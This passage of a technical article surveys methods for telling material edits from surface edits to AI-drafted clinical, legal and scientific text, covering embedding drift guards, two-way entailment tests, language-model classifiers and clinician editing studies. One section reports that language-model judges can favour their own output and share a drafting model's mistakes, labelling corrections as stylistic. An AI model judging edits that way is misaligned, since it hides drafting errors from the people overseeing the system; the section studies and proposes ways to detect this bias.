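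There were ten originals for each of two tasks, which gave 80 pairs, and Frias scored them with nine configurations of seven embedding models.

Frias compared reversals in similar wording with restatements in different wording. The reversal moved the embedding less in all 180 cases, and the restatement moved it 2.6 to 10.3 times as far. But when the pairs had similar word overlap, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. Frias had briefly treated the first result as a main finding, but dropped it after a review showed that it came from the difference in wording.

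This undermines the common claim that embeddings cannot represent negation. Frias suggests that the claim may come from tests that made the same comparison without matching word overlap. With word overlap held constant, the two strongest configurations distinguished reversals from paraphrases fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90. AUROC is the chance that a random paraphrase pair scores higher than a random reversal pair, so guessing gives 0.5. The drift guard's configuration did no better than guessing across the full set of pairs, so the claim may still hold for some models.

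Two other studies also found information about negation in embeddings. In models that handle both images and text, *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding "not" moved the text's embedding by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction. Cao gave more weight to the embedding values that best separated negations from paraphrases, which made negation recognition much better without changing the models. As in the toy example, the embeddings contained the information, but ordinary cosine similarity gave it too little weight.

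A fixed threshold still fails because people's edits vary in how many words they share with the original. The best thresholds for pairs with similar wording and pairs with different wording differed by 0.11 to 0.56. Frias also tested five commonly used thresholds, measuring balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. Across 90 combinations of configuration, threshold and task, the median was 0.525 and the maximum was 0.700, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

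The drift guard caught none of 56 edits that changed the meaning of an instruction. One edit turned "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" into an instruction to administer it, yet the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.9608. All 56 edits scored at least 0.832, well above the alarm threshold of 0.60. A higher threshold would not have helped much, because 15 harmless rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, in the same range as the dangerous edits. Even with the best threshold for each of the two sets of edits, balanced accuracy was only 0.573 on the first and 0.550 on the second. The scores were least useful for changes of quantity and for weakened duties, such as "must" becoming "should", rather than for negation.

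As an obvious repair, Frias gave the program the word overlap as well as the cosine, fitted this combination to the 80 pairs, and tested it on the drift guard's two sets of edits. It scored 0.750 on the first set but 0.533 on the second, which came from a separate writing session, because the relation between wording and meaning differed between the sets. If a hospital tested such a classifier only on its cardiologists' edits, the score could drop in the same way on its surgeons' edits.

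The audit used only ten pairs in each cell of the design, one annotator and one deployed system, so its exact figures may not hold elsewhere. However, Cao and Li et al. both report results in the same direction, using different sentences and mostly different models.

### Entailment in both directions

Cosine similarity is the same whichever text comes first, so it can't distinguish adding a warning from deleting one. Entailment depends on the order of the texts, and the task of judging it is called natural language inference (NLI). An NLI model takes two texts and estimates how likely the first is to entail the second, contradict it, or do neither.

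In practice, NLI uses a looser standard of entailment than logic does. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives the example of "Tom is thin" entailing "Tom is not overweight", which follows from the meanings of the words but not from the logical form of the sentences.

To classify an edit, a program runs the model twice, once in each direction, and looks up the result:

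| Draft entails final version? | Final version entails draft? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equivalent |
| No | Yes | Addition or narrowing |
| Yes | No | Deletion or weakening |
| Contradicts it | Contradicts it | Reversal |
| No | No | Neither: the claims differ but can both be true |

The entailment test must be run in both directions. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026), which compares mathematical statements with their translations into formal code, points out that a one-way test cannot distinguish a statement from a strictly stronger one or, if run the other way, from a strictly weaker one. A program that checked only whether the final version entails the draft would classify every added warning as a surface edit.

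Here is how some edits come out. The changes in the first two rows come from Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*.

| Draft | Final version | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Some streams are polluted | All streams are polluted | Addition or narrowing |
| It holds roughly 1.5% water | It holds exactly 1.5% water | Addition or narrowing |
| All patients need a blood test | All patients over 60 need a blood test | Deletion or weakening |
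| The dressing stays on for two weeks | The dressing stays on for two weeks. Heavy bleeding is an emergency. | Addition or narrowing |
| Her total dose today was 10 mg | Her total dose today was 20 mg | Reversal |
| She lives with her husband | She lives near her daughter | Neither |

In this table, an edit narrows a claim when the new version rules out more possibilities. Changing "roughly 1.5%" to "exactly 1.5%" is a narrowing because a true value of 1.49% fits only the first version. Changing "all patients" to "all patients over 60" is a weakening because the sentence claims less, even though the group it covers is smaller. The label alone therefore doesn't show whether a scope change made the group larger or smaller.

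The effect of changing a number also depends on the words around it. Changing a dose from "at least 10 mg" to "at least 20 mg" narrows the claim, because any dose that fits the final version also fits the draft.

The table also identifies changes that are easy to mistake for style edits. At Irvine, "due to" became "likely due to", which weakens the claim, and "pain" became "myalgia" (muscle pain), which narrows it.

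### How accurate the tests are

Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, compared similarity scores and NLI on the same 373 edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes. Each edit changed a word or two and altered the sentence's legal force, for example by replacing "must" with "may" or swapping the insurer and the insured. To put the scores on one scale, Baral measured how far each fell for the edited sentence as a share of how far it fell for an unrelated one:

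> margin = (identical − edited) / (identical − unrelated)

One version of BERTScore gave identical sentences an average score of 1, edited sentences 0.982 and unrelated sentences 0.193. Its margin, the drop in score for edited sentences divided by the drop for unrelated ones, was 0.018/0.807, or 0.022. None of the seven embedding and BERTScore measures had a margin above 0.039. Two-way NLI, which took the lower of the two entailment scores, had a margin of 0.670, and a prompted language model had a margin of 0.370.

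However, the NLI model gave sentences an average probability of only 0.78 of entailing themselves. A program can avoid this error by skipping unchanged sentences, but it can't skip harmless rewrites. Hoche and colleagues tested NLI models on 1,000 pairs of correct answers in which one was much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris" and a sentence naming Paris as France's capital. The average score was 0.29, even though both answers in each pair gave the same fact. So while similarity scores miss reversals, NLI also raises false alarms, which matter most where material edits are rare. Baral's test could not measure these false alarms because it contained no harmless rewrites.

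Accuracy on negation varies widely with the test material. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports 78.9% for a standard model on 150 examples that combined negation with shared wording, and 82.7% for a model trained to avoid shortcuts. According to *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026), models score close to the maximum on two negation tests after training on examples of the same kind. But when Frias replaced the cosine in the drift guard with an NLI model, the AUROC was 0.831 on one set of edits and 0.533 on the set from a separate writing session. The second figure is imprecise because it comes from only 40 edits (confidence interval 0.36 to 0.71).

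*Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) found that NLI models can also treat accusations as true and expected events as having happened. For example, from a sentence about a man who anticipated cold weather on his trip, a model concluded that the weather was cold. A classifier with this weakness could miss a clinician's change from "has stopped smoking" to "says she has stopped smoking".

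### What the labels leave out

Even a perfect entailment test would not show whether an edit is material. It would register an addition whether a clinician added "It was a pleasure to see Ms. [NAME]" or "Call the clinic if the wound bleeds through the dressing". It would also treat deleting a drug allergy the same as deleting the colour of a patient's coat. To separate material edits from trivial ones, a program needs information about who will read the text and what they will do with it.

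Entailment tests handle duties and permissions poorly, because entailment concerns truth and an instruction such as "Avoid ibuprofen" is neither true nor false. A program can rephrase it as "The patient must avoid ibuprofen", but the test can still understate a change from "must" to "may". In standard deontic logic, the formal theory of duties and permissions, whatever is obligatory is also permitted. Changing "The supplier must notify the buyer" to "may notify" therefore counts as a weakening, the same label a deleted adjective gets, even though it removes the supplier's duty. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that even the best language models they tested were often inconsistent when inferring permission from duty.

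The label sometimes depends on the logic used. Suppose a lease says "The tenant may give notice by email or letter", and a lawyer deletes "email or". Most readers would say that the draft allowed notice by letter and the final version drops an option, so the edit is a deletion. But in standard deontic logic, "may do A" entails "may do A or B", and not the reverse. Only the final version then entails the draft, so the same edit counts as an addition or narrowing. Ozeki and colleagues discuss this mismatch, known as the free choice paradox, with the example of permission to eat an apple or a banana.

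Long documents cause further trouble, because many tools compare a sentence with only a few others. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, studied six tools that check summaries against their sources, two of which apply NLI models to pairs of sentences. They had a language model rewrite the summaries in seven ways meant to keep the facts. All the tools' scores changed to some extent, and logically equivalent negations, such as "not unsafe" for "safe", caused particular difficulty. No human checked that every rewrite kept the facts, so some of the changes in score may have been justified.

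More context helped some tools much more than others. On summaries of court judgments, adding two sentences on either side of each piece of evidence raised the average score of a tool called AlignScore from 0.36 to 0.64. The average scores of the two NLI tools rose only from 0.36 to 0.39 and from 0.33 to 0.34. More context can't help if the program never compares the sentences that the edit affects. If a lawyer changes a contract's definition of "business day" to include Saturdays, every deadline in the contract may move, but a sentence-by-sentence comparison will report only the changed definition.

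## Language models as edit classifiers

A language model might be able to tell that a new definition of "business day" moves every deadline in a contract, because a developer can give it the whole contract and tell it who will rely on the text. A program that compares sentences one at a time can't detect that effect. How well the model does depends largely on what else the prompt contains and which labels it can choose from.

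### What the model receives

The model first needs a list of what changed. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of how people rework their prompts for AI-written stories, uses a program that compares two versions word by word and numbers the removed and added passages. The program joins changes separated by at most three unchanged words, so that the classifier doesn't receive a single edit in pieces. In a clinic note, this rule could combine a substantive edit with a harmless one. If a clinician changed "Lexapro 10 mg every morning" to "escitalopram 20 mg each morning", the classifier would receive the new dose and the harmless change to "each" as one edit, because only "mg" separates them.

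*From Granular Revision Operations to Meaningful Revision Units* (2026) tests whether language models can group small changes into larger units. It points out that earlier work on classifying edits assumed that someone had already marked out the edits. *Actionable Feedback* uses one prompt to both split and label the edits. The model must copy the wording of each edit exactly, so a program can search both texts for the copied words and discard any edit the model invented.

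Some edits can be judged only in context. Replacing "the drug" with "ibuprofen" changes nothing if the previous sentence is about ibuprofen, but it changes the instruction if that sentence is about aspirin. *NewsEdits 2.0* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2024) therefore gave its classifier the old and new sentences along with both versions of the full article. In one example, a reporter added that a tsunami had hit the Fukushima plant, the site of an earlier disaster. The surrounding sentences help show that the addition is background to a new event.

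The classifier may also receive the source material, such as the recording of a clinic visit, which it needs to judge whether an edit is grounded. An edit is grounded if the information the AI system had when it wrote the draft supports it. But the source can make it harder for the classifier to judge whether the edit changed the substance. If the recording supports a clinician's correction, the model may classify the correction as minor even though it changes what the next reader of the note will do. It is probably safer to ask first whether the edit changed the substance, without providing the source, and then ask in a separate request whether the edit was grounded.

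### Labels and definitions

The rubric is the part of the prompt that defines the labels. *Actionable Feedback* classes an edit as clinical if it changes diagnoses, treatments, symptoms or other medical information, and as non-clinical if it changes only things like grammar or layout. These definitions are clear, but like the codes at Irvine, they describe the content of an edit rather than its consequences.

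Label names matter as well as their definitions. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, tested "typed decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The main one was Jev, from the company TypeSafe, and they cite evidence that it can follow an option's name rather than its definition. "Material" has one meaning in accounting and another in everyday speech, so a label such as "changes what the patient should do" is probably better.

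Annotators also develop conventions that label names don't convey. In one collection of hateful posts, they included posts promoting hate groups under "Incitement to Violence". Jev applied the label literally and gave it to 85 posts, while the annotators had given it to 150. Jev scored below the published method on 34 test sets, and Šuppa and Kopčan thought such conventions were the main cause on 18 of them. A language model drafted these explanations and one of the researchers checked them, so the count is rough. When the researchers stated the conventions in the prompts, scores rose by only 2.5 points on average, which suggests that stating them solves at most part of the problem.

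According to Lan and colleagues, classifiers usually give one label to a sentence edit but can give several to a revised paragraph or document. Allowing several labels is safer for finding material edits, because a program can flag an edit if any of its labels is material.

Developers often ask the model for a rationale as well as a label. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues gave Llama2-70B, an open language model from 2023, five worked examples of edits to scientific papers and asked it to label others. It was right 59% of the time when the examples contained only labels, 62% when a rationale followed each label, and 53% when the rationale came first. With a sample of about 1,000 edits, the three-point gain could be partly luck, but the six-point loss is less likely to be. A language model writes its answer from left to right, so a rationale that follows the label cannot have influenced it. The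 gain presumably came from the rationales in the examples. Such a rationale gives reviewers a possible justification of the label, but it doesn't show them how the model chose it. Newer models that reason at length before answering may not show the same pattern.

### Letting the model abstain

A classifier can pass doubtful edits to a person, usually by leaving any edit below a confidence threshold unlabelled. Šuppa and Kopčan tried this method on 13 test sets, none of them about edits. When it labelled every item, Jev scored below the published accuracy on six of the sets. On three of those six, it usually matched the published accuracy when it labelled only the items above a threshold, which were between 41% and 87% of the total. On the other three, no threshold raised its accuracy that far.

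The threshold is useful only if the model's stated confidence is close to its actual accuracy. In one test, Jev's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average, and a simple rescaling based on 400 labelled items cut this to about 5. Abstention also can't catch errors the model makes with full confidence. On a set of requests to a virtual assistant, Jev gave the correct answer a probability that rounded to 0.00 in 1.8% of cases.

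Someone still has to read the edits that the model leaves unlabelled. If a hospital's software counts these abstentions as surface edits, it will hide the changes that were hardest for the model to classify.

### Scientific papers

The best-studied test for general prose is *Re3*, in which Ruan and colleagues labelled sentence edits to scientific papers as grammar, clarity, fact or evidence, claim, or other. Researchers usually score such classifiers with F1, which combines precision and recall:

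> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A precision of 53% and a recall of 80% give an F1 of 64%. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all labels before computing F1, so common labels affect it more.

Llama2-70B did best when the prompt included three labelled edits similar to the one being classified, along with the fixed examples and their rationales. Matching edits by how the embeddings changed between the old and new sentences worked better than matching sentences by content. Accuracy was 65% on a sample of modified sentences and 70% on the full test set, where macro-F1 was 69.

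The higher figure is partly due to the added and deleted sentences, which are easier to classify. The full set contained 3,891 of these and 5,045 modified sentences. Authors in this collection never added or deleted a whole sentence merely to improve the language, so the grammar and clarity labels are always wrong for those edits. The modified sentences are a better test of a materiality classifier, because a changed fact in them can look like a change of wording.

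In a follow-up the same year, *Are Large Language Models Good Classifiers?*, the same three researchers compared prompting with fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's internal weights using labelled examples. Fine-tuning was far better. Šuppa and Kopčan returned to the follow-up's test set of 2,312 edits in 2026:

| Classifier | Labelled edits used to build it | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model, 2024 | None for training | 37.0 |
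| Jev with a prompt, 2026 | None | 66.7 |
| Jev with questions improved by automatic search, 2026 | 500, plus a validation set | 73.9 |
| Small fine-tuned model, 2026 | 500, plus a validation set | 75.1 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B, 2026 | 500, plus a validation set | 81.7 |
| Best fine-tuned model, 2024 | Full training set | 84.3 |

Prompting has improved much, but it still trails a 2024 model trained on this collection's labels. Decision models from Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft also scored below 84.3 with a prompt alone. Small fine-tuned models can also beat larger prompted ones on other kinds of text classification, as Edwards and Camacho-Collados (2024) found in a comparison on 16 datasets. These results don't show how well a model that reasons before answering would do, because decision models return their probabilities directly.

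The rows with 500 labels are the most useful for a hospital or law firm. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, came within three points of the best result after about an hour of training on one high-end chip. It was fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. But a model fine-tuned on scientific papers may do worse on discharge letters. Lan and colleagues warn that automatic labelling is sensitive to such changes of domain, so the 500 labels should come from the kind of text the classifier will be used on.

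### Which mistakes matter

Llama2-70B and the human annotators often confused changes of claim with changes of fact. Ruan and colleagues suggest this happened because authors phrase opinions as facts and often put both in the same sentence. The model also overused the label "clarity", giving it to changes of fact or evidence more than twice as often as to changes of grammar or claim (7.84%, against 3.54% and 3.05%).

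Confusing changes of fact with changes of claim does little harm to a materiality classifier, but labelling them as clarity edits does. Suppose a model receives 100 changes of fact and labels 75 as fact, 15 as claim and 10 as clarity, so its recall for facts is 75%. If the developer merges fact and claim into one material category, recall rises to 90% because the 15 edits labelled as claim now count as correct. The 10 labelled as clarity still count as surface edits, so a reviewer who reads only flagged edits won't see them.

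It is easy to mislabel a change of fact as a clarity edit, because many changes of fact also make a sentence clearer or more precise. When an author changes "several patients" to "seven patients", the new version is clearer, but it also makes a claim that someone can check. A prompt that calls the second text the "improved version" may make this mistake more likely. It is better to ask whether the reader would believe or do anything different, and to put questions about style in a separate field.

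### News and Wikipedia

Spangher and colleagues worked with journalists to develop 20 detailed labels for edits, in four groups: fact, style, narrative and other. Professional journalists then labelled about 9,200 sentence pairs from 507 pairs of article versions. A fine-tuned model that could process long texts could give each edit any number of labels, including none.

The model's best overall micro-F1 of 75.1 overstates its performance on the edits that matter most, those with factual labels, where its various versions scored only between 45 and 55. The overall figure also includes the group "other", whose labels, such as "unchanged", may be easier to classify. When the researchers used only the broad groups, the version that did best on facts reached an F1 of 59.4 for facts and 66.2 for style.

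The experiment also suggests that entailment tests, which work poorly by themselves, can help a language model classify edits. Adding an entailment model's output to the input raised macro-F1 on the detailed factual labels from 32.0 to 45.7. Labels for the type of quotation raised it to 49.8. The language model could use this added information together with the rest of the article.

Factual edits to a news article often update sentences that were true when the reporter wrote them, because the event has since moved on. Similarly, a clinician may edit a clinic note because a test result arrived after the software wrote the draft. The edit changes the note's substance, but it isn't evidence of the draft's quality.

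VitaminC, a collection of factual Wikipedia edits, pairs sentences with claims instead of labeling each edit's intention. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021) describes collecting about 200 million revisions, mostly of popular articles and the pages they link to, and keeping the old and new versions of each modified sentence. For example, if an edit raises a film's earnings from $98 million to $104 million, the claim "The film earned more than $100 million" is false according to the old sentence and true according to the new one.

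The collection has 488,904 pairs of a claim and a sentence, according to *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026). A third of them come from revisions that annotators wrote themselves. About 47% of the real revisions change a number. Embeddings handle numbers badly, so the collection is a good test for classifiers. The paper extracted 5,227 cases in which the correct verdict on a claim changes only because a number did.

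A materiality classifier could test whether an edit affects claims that readers rely on. A hospital would list such claims, for example "The patient may take aspirin tomorrow", and have a model check each one against the draft and the final version. If any result differs between the two versions, the edit is material to those readers. This ties the label to a decision, so a change from $104 million to $106 million would not count if readers care only whether the figure exceeds $100 million. However, the method misses changes to anything that nobody thought to list, such as a warning about an unexpected danger.

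### Four checks without expert labels

Expert labels are expensive, but a developer can test a classifier by building pairs of texts whose correct label is known in advance. Four kinds of pair reveal different faults.

A developer can enter the same text as both the draft and the final version to catch models that invent edits because they were told to list them. Any answer other than "no change" is a false alarm.

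To test whether order affects the labels, the developer swaps the draft and the final version. The main label, material or surface, should stay the same, while an addition should become a deletion. If the main label changes, the model may be responding to the position of the texts or judging whether the second one is better. The developer should first measure how often labels change when the input is identical. When Šuppa and Kopčan sent identical requests to Jev twice, 173 of 6,324 labels (2.7%) changed, so a similar rate after a swap would not be evidence of a problem with order.

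Testing with harmless paraphrases, where the final version changes many words but keeps the meaning, catches classifiers that respond to the amount of changed text. A careless paraphrase may change the substance, as replacing "pain" with "myalgia" does. Mechanical changes are safest, such as replacing "two weeks" with "14 days" or turning a sentence into a list.

In a **planted reversal** test, the developer changes one word so that the text means the opposite, for example by deleting "not" or replacing "before" with "after". This catches classifiers that miss small changes or label them "clarity". Including several harmless rewordings in the same passage makes the test harder and more realistic.

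A classifier can pass some of these checks and still be useless:

| Faulty classifier | Identical texts | Swapped order | Harmless paraphrase | Planted reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything surface | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Calls everything material | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Flags edits that change many words | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Flags edits that make the text longer | Passes | Fails | Fails if the paraphrase is longer | Fails if the edit deletes "not" |

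The number of pairs also limits what a check can show. If a classifier catches all of 60 planted reversals, its true miss rate for such reversals could still be nearly 5%, at 95% confidence. Real material edits are also often subtler than planted ones. In a student's essay, for example, adding the word "mainland" narrowed a claim. Failing a check is therefore much stronger evidence that a classifier is unreliable than passing is that it works. A classifier that flags every change of meaning, including an added "It was a pleasure to see Ms. [NAME]", could pass all four checks without being able to tell what matters to the reader.

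### When several models agree

Another way to need fewer expert labels is to have several models classify each edit and use the majority label. As with human coders, a vote corrects only mistakes that the voters don't share. If all the models make the same mistake, their agreement makes the wrong label look reliable.

Language models seem to share mistakes. Šuppa and Kopčan report that Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch found decision models and ordinary language models making some of the same errors when grading against a rubric, perhaps because neither knew the graders' unstated conventions. In Šuppa and Kopčan's own tests, such a convention seemed to be Jev's main problem on some test sets. The models from Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft all scored below the published method on every one of those sets they ran. Several models can agree on the wrong label if no prompt mentions that a hospital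 treats "no obvious disease" as materially different from "no disease".

Models from different vendors aren't necessarily independent. Microsoft-Decision-1 and Cloudflare's Clef-flash are both further-trained versions of the same open model, Qwen3.5-9B, so a hospital that bought both to get a second opinion would be getting it from a closely related model.

Agreement between models shows that they apply the prompt consistently, but showing that they apply it correctly requires human labels. Disagreement is more useful because it identifies edits that a person should read.

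### When the drafter and the classifier are related

The most worrying case is a classifier from the same model family as the system that wrote the draft. If the drafting model treats two drug names as interchangeable when they aren't, the classifier may make the same mistake. It would then label the clinician's correction as a change of wording, and the hospital's statistics would omit the error.

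Language models that judge texts can also favour their own output. This bias matters most when they classify whether an edit was justified or improved the draft, because they could reject good corrections. Judging whether the meaning changed leaves less room for preference, though a model that judges an edit unnecessary may be more likely to label it stylistic.

A developer can reduce the risk by using a classifier from another model family and by hiding which text a person edited. Hiding this only partly helps, because a model may still recognize its own style.

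Researchers can also test for the bias without expert labels. Suppose companies X and Y each supply a drafting model and a classifier, and both classifiers label the same human edits to both sets of drafts. X's classifier flags 30% of the edits to X's drafts as substantive and 40% of those to Y's. This difference alone doesn't prove bias, because X's drafts may contain fewer serious errors. But if Y's classifier flags 40% of both, the two classifiers disagree about X's drafts in particular, and at least one of them may be flagging too few edits to drafts from its own company's model. Experts could then label only the edits on which the classifiers disagree to find out which one is making the errors.

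## Medical text

An edit to a clinical document is material if it changes a diagnosis, a treatment, how urgently someone must act, or the patient's follow-up. *Reporting Practice Matters* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave radiologists a practical version of this test for pairs of X-ray reports. Two reports are equivalent if a treating physician reading either one "would identify the same findings, and reach the same clinical decisions".

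Many edits are easy to label this way. Replacing "high blood pressure" with "hypertension" changes no decision. If a draft attributes a transplant to the patient when the patient's husband had it, deleting it corrects the patient's history and may change which drugs the next doctor considers safe. Edits that make a statement more or less certain are much harder to label.

### One added word

Researchers disagree about how to classify a clinician's change from "due to" to "likely due to". Guo and colleagues classified it as an edit to language and style. *Actionable Feedback* lists changes of confidence among its clinical edits, but its instructions to expert annotators also give hedging as an example of personal preference. Jeong and colleagues count a changed hedge as style if the writer's confidence stays about the same, as when "worrisome for" becomes "concerning for".

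Suppose a note says that the numbness in a patient's feet is due to diabetes. The next doctor may see no reason to test for a vitamin deficiency, which can also cause numbness. Changing this to "likely due to diabetes" allows for other causes, so the added word could lead to a test. If the note already includes an order for the test, the word probably changes nothing.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, measured how often clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, change hedging language in AI-drafted notes. They compared 62,811 pairs of draft and final note sections from two commercial products. Three reviewers marked whether each of 536 hedging terms makes a statement more certain, less certain or neither (kappa 0.72). A program matched similar sentences in the two versions and counted these terms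 in the words that clinicians had replaced.

In 4,803 sections, the replaced text had no hedge in the draft but at least one in the final version, and in 3,135 sections the reverse was true. The program also used the reviewers' labels to score the direction of the change in 6,568 sections. Of these, 3,440 became less certain, 2,516 became more certain and 612 did neither. Zhou and colleagues conclude that clinicians tend to make drafts more tentative.

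The counts are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the clinicians also wrote more. The replaced text grew from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.45, while the number of hedging terms in it rose from 6,990 to 10,381. The rate was about 2.9 terms per 100 words before editing and 3.0 after, so the extra length could explain nearly all of the increase. Length also affects the direction scores, which add up the terms. The list has 386 terms for uncertainty but only 46 for certainty, so longer text will usually score as less certain.

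The list also includes "or" and "if", which often have nothing to do with doubt about a diagnosis. Eight of the ten most common swaps involve one of these two words. In the other two swaps, which are more informative, clinicians changed "likely" to "possibly" 71 times and to "possible" 20 times. Both versions contain a hedge, so a classifier that only checks whether a hedge is present would miss the change.

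The study may also have missed some of the smallest edits. It treated two sentences as identical if they scored at least 97 out of 100 for similarity. A common formula for such scores divides twice the number of matching characters by the combined length of the sentences. Under that formula, adding "likely" to a sentence of 120 characters gives a score of 97.2, so the program would record no edit. The main comparisons also leave out the 382,138 sentences that clinicians deleted or added whole, far more than the 52,542 they reworded.

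### Clinicians' own reasons

The two texts don't show why someone added a hedge. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, asked 30 clinicians at Irvine who use a product from the company Abridge. Their reasons fell into four groups:

| Reason for editing | Clinicians who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Correct errors of fact, transcription or speaker | 17 |
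| Add detail that their specialty needs | 25 |
| Meet billing and legal standards, and match the evidence | 25 |
| Make the note professional and quick to read | 26 |

Clinicians can add the same hedge for several of these reasons. One clinician had told the patient "possibly this", but the draft stated it as definite. Adding "possibly" corrects an error, and the recording would confirm it. Another clinician writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" as legal protection in case the diagnosis turns out differently. A primary care clinician said notes always have to say "likely due to", "because there are always other possibilities", but a hedge added to every diagnosis gives little information about any particular patient.

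A classifier with access to the recording could identify the first kind of hedge. It would still struggle to tell legal caution from medical doubt, because a clinician may not mention either aloud.

The interviews also show that an edit can matter to someone other than the next doctor. A neurosurgeon described making sure the history states how many weeks of physical therapy the patient has had, because insurers require this before approving an operation. The number may not affect the surgeon's decision to operate, but without it the patient might not get the operation.

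All 30 clinicians were frequent users or local champions of the product, and two of them co-wrote the paper. They explained standard examples and described their own habits, but did not go through their own edits one by one. The interviews are therefore good evidence of why clinicians edit, but not of how common each reason is among edits.

### Rewording at scale

A dictionary may be enough to recognise some edits made for a professional tone. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, tried this on 71,173 pairs of note sections from Irvine. Their dictionary contained 71,386 pairs of lay terms and clinical equivalents. A program recorded a substitution whenever a lay term disappeared from a section and its clinical equivalent appeared there.

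The 7,576 identified substitutions accounted for only about 1.2% of the lay terms that clinicians deleted. Clinicians mostly shortened the notes, reducing the number of lay terms by 28% and clinical terms by 29%.

Some of the substitutions also change more than the wording. Replacing "flu shot" with "vaccine", one of the listed pairs, omits which vaccine the patient had. Another pair is "seizure disorder" and "epilepsy", and epilepsy may be a more specific diagnosis. The program doesn't check that the two terms refer to the same thing. If a clinician deleted a sentence about a flu shot and added one about a tetanus vaccine, the program would record a change of vocabulary.

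How much a note changes also depends heavily on who edits it. Cho and colleagues sorted 207 clinicians into three groups. The 28 heaviest editors cut an average of 133 lay terms, compared with about 17 for the 175 moderate editors, and four clinicians changed nothing. If a hospital compares two products by counting edits, any difference could therefore come from the clinicians who use them.

### Three labels for each edit

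*Actionable Feedback* labels edits along three axes to find those suitable for training models. It separates clinical from non-clinical edits, marks whether each clinical edit is grounded, and distinguishes global edits, which most clinicians would make to the same draft, from personal edits, which reflect one clinician's preferences.

The clinical label is the closest to materiality, but it isn't the same. The instructions to annotators list changing "recent headache" to "headache since 5 days ago" as a clinical edit, whether or not the date affects the patient's care. The other two labels are assigned on different grounds, and edits with either label can still be material. A clinician who adds an allergy that the patient mentioned in the corridor makes an ungrounded edit, but it could prevent a dangerous prescription. A cautious doctor might make a personal edit by adding a hedge that leads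 a colleague to order a test.

The language model GPT-5.5 assigned the labels, and the researchers compared a sample of them with clinicians' judgments. The intervals below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the reported counts.

| Axis | Model agrees with experts | 95% interval | Experts unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical or non-clinical | 18 of 24 (75%) | 55–88% | 21 of 25 edits (84%) |
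| Grounded or ungrounded | 117 of 150 (78%) | 71–84% | 149 of 236 claims (63%) |
| Global or personal | 13 of 25 (52%) | 33–70% | 16 of 25 edits (64%) |

The middle row covers edits to drafts by one model, Gemma-3-4B-IT. Agreement was 80% and 75% for the two other drafting models. Here the researchers reused clinicians' existing judgments of whether the patient's records supported each claim in a discharge summary, so they could test only edits that matched one of those claims.

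For the other two axes, three nurse practitioners judged each edit by majority vote. The last column understates how consistent they were, because unanimity among three people is a stricter standard than agreement between two. If none of the edits split them three ways, any two of them agreed about 89% of the time on whether an edit was clinical and 76% of the time on whether it was global. The model agreed with their majority only 75% of the time on whether an edit was clinical and 52% of the time, about the same as random guessing, on whether it was global.

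A hospital also can't use the 75% to predict how accurate the clinical label would be on its own notes. The researchers chose almost equal numbers of edits that the model had tagged clinical and non-clinical, but only about 11% of the edits in their full data had the non-clinical tag. The model's accuracy on the full data would be about 56% if all six of its mistakes were on edits it had tagged clinical, and about 94% if they were all on edits it had tagged non-clinical.

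These edits were also simulated. No public collection of real clinician edits existed, so GPT-5.5 rewrote AI drafts to match discharge summaries that clinicians had written. The same model then labelled the changes, which may be easier to label than the edits busy clinicians make.

The model flagged 57% of 30,000 real edited notes as containing an ungrounded edit. One author reviewed 20 notes and judged the model right in 80% of cases, which suggests that it correctly flagged about 46% of all the notes. Because the sample was so small, that share could be anywhere from 33% to 52%. The estimate also leaves out any ungrounded edits in the notes the model didn't flag.

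Five of the six authors list an affiliation with Abridge, which sells software that drafts clinic notes, and the company helps fund the sixth author's laboratory. Abridge stands to benefit when an edit is labeled ungrounded or personal, because such an edit doesn't count as a fault in the draft. This doesn't show that the results are biased, but a hospital using the labels to judge a product should have its own clinicians check them.

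### Judging severity in radiology

A hospital usually wants to know both what kind of change was made and how serious it is. *RADAR* (Sun, Jagtiani and colleagues, 2026) tested models on both, with data from 50 emergency CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. For each scan, a trainee radiologist had written a preliminary report and a senior radiologist had revised it. Although people wrote these drafts, the review process resembles the one for AI drafts.

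GPT-4o listed the differences between the two reports. A radiologist removed false entries, added missed ones and turned each difference into a short suggested edit. An experienced radiologist then labelled every edit in three ways:

- its type (correction, addition or clarification)
- the severity of the problem it fixes (critical, moderate or negligible)
- whether the scan supports it (agree, partially agree or disagree)

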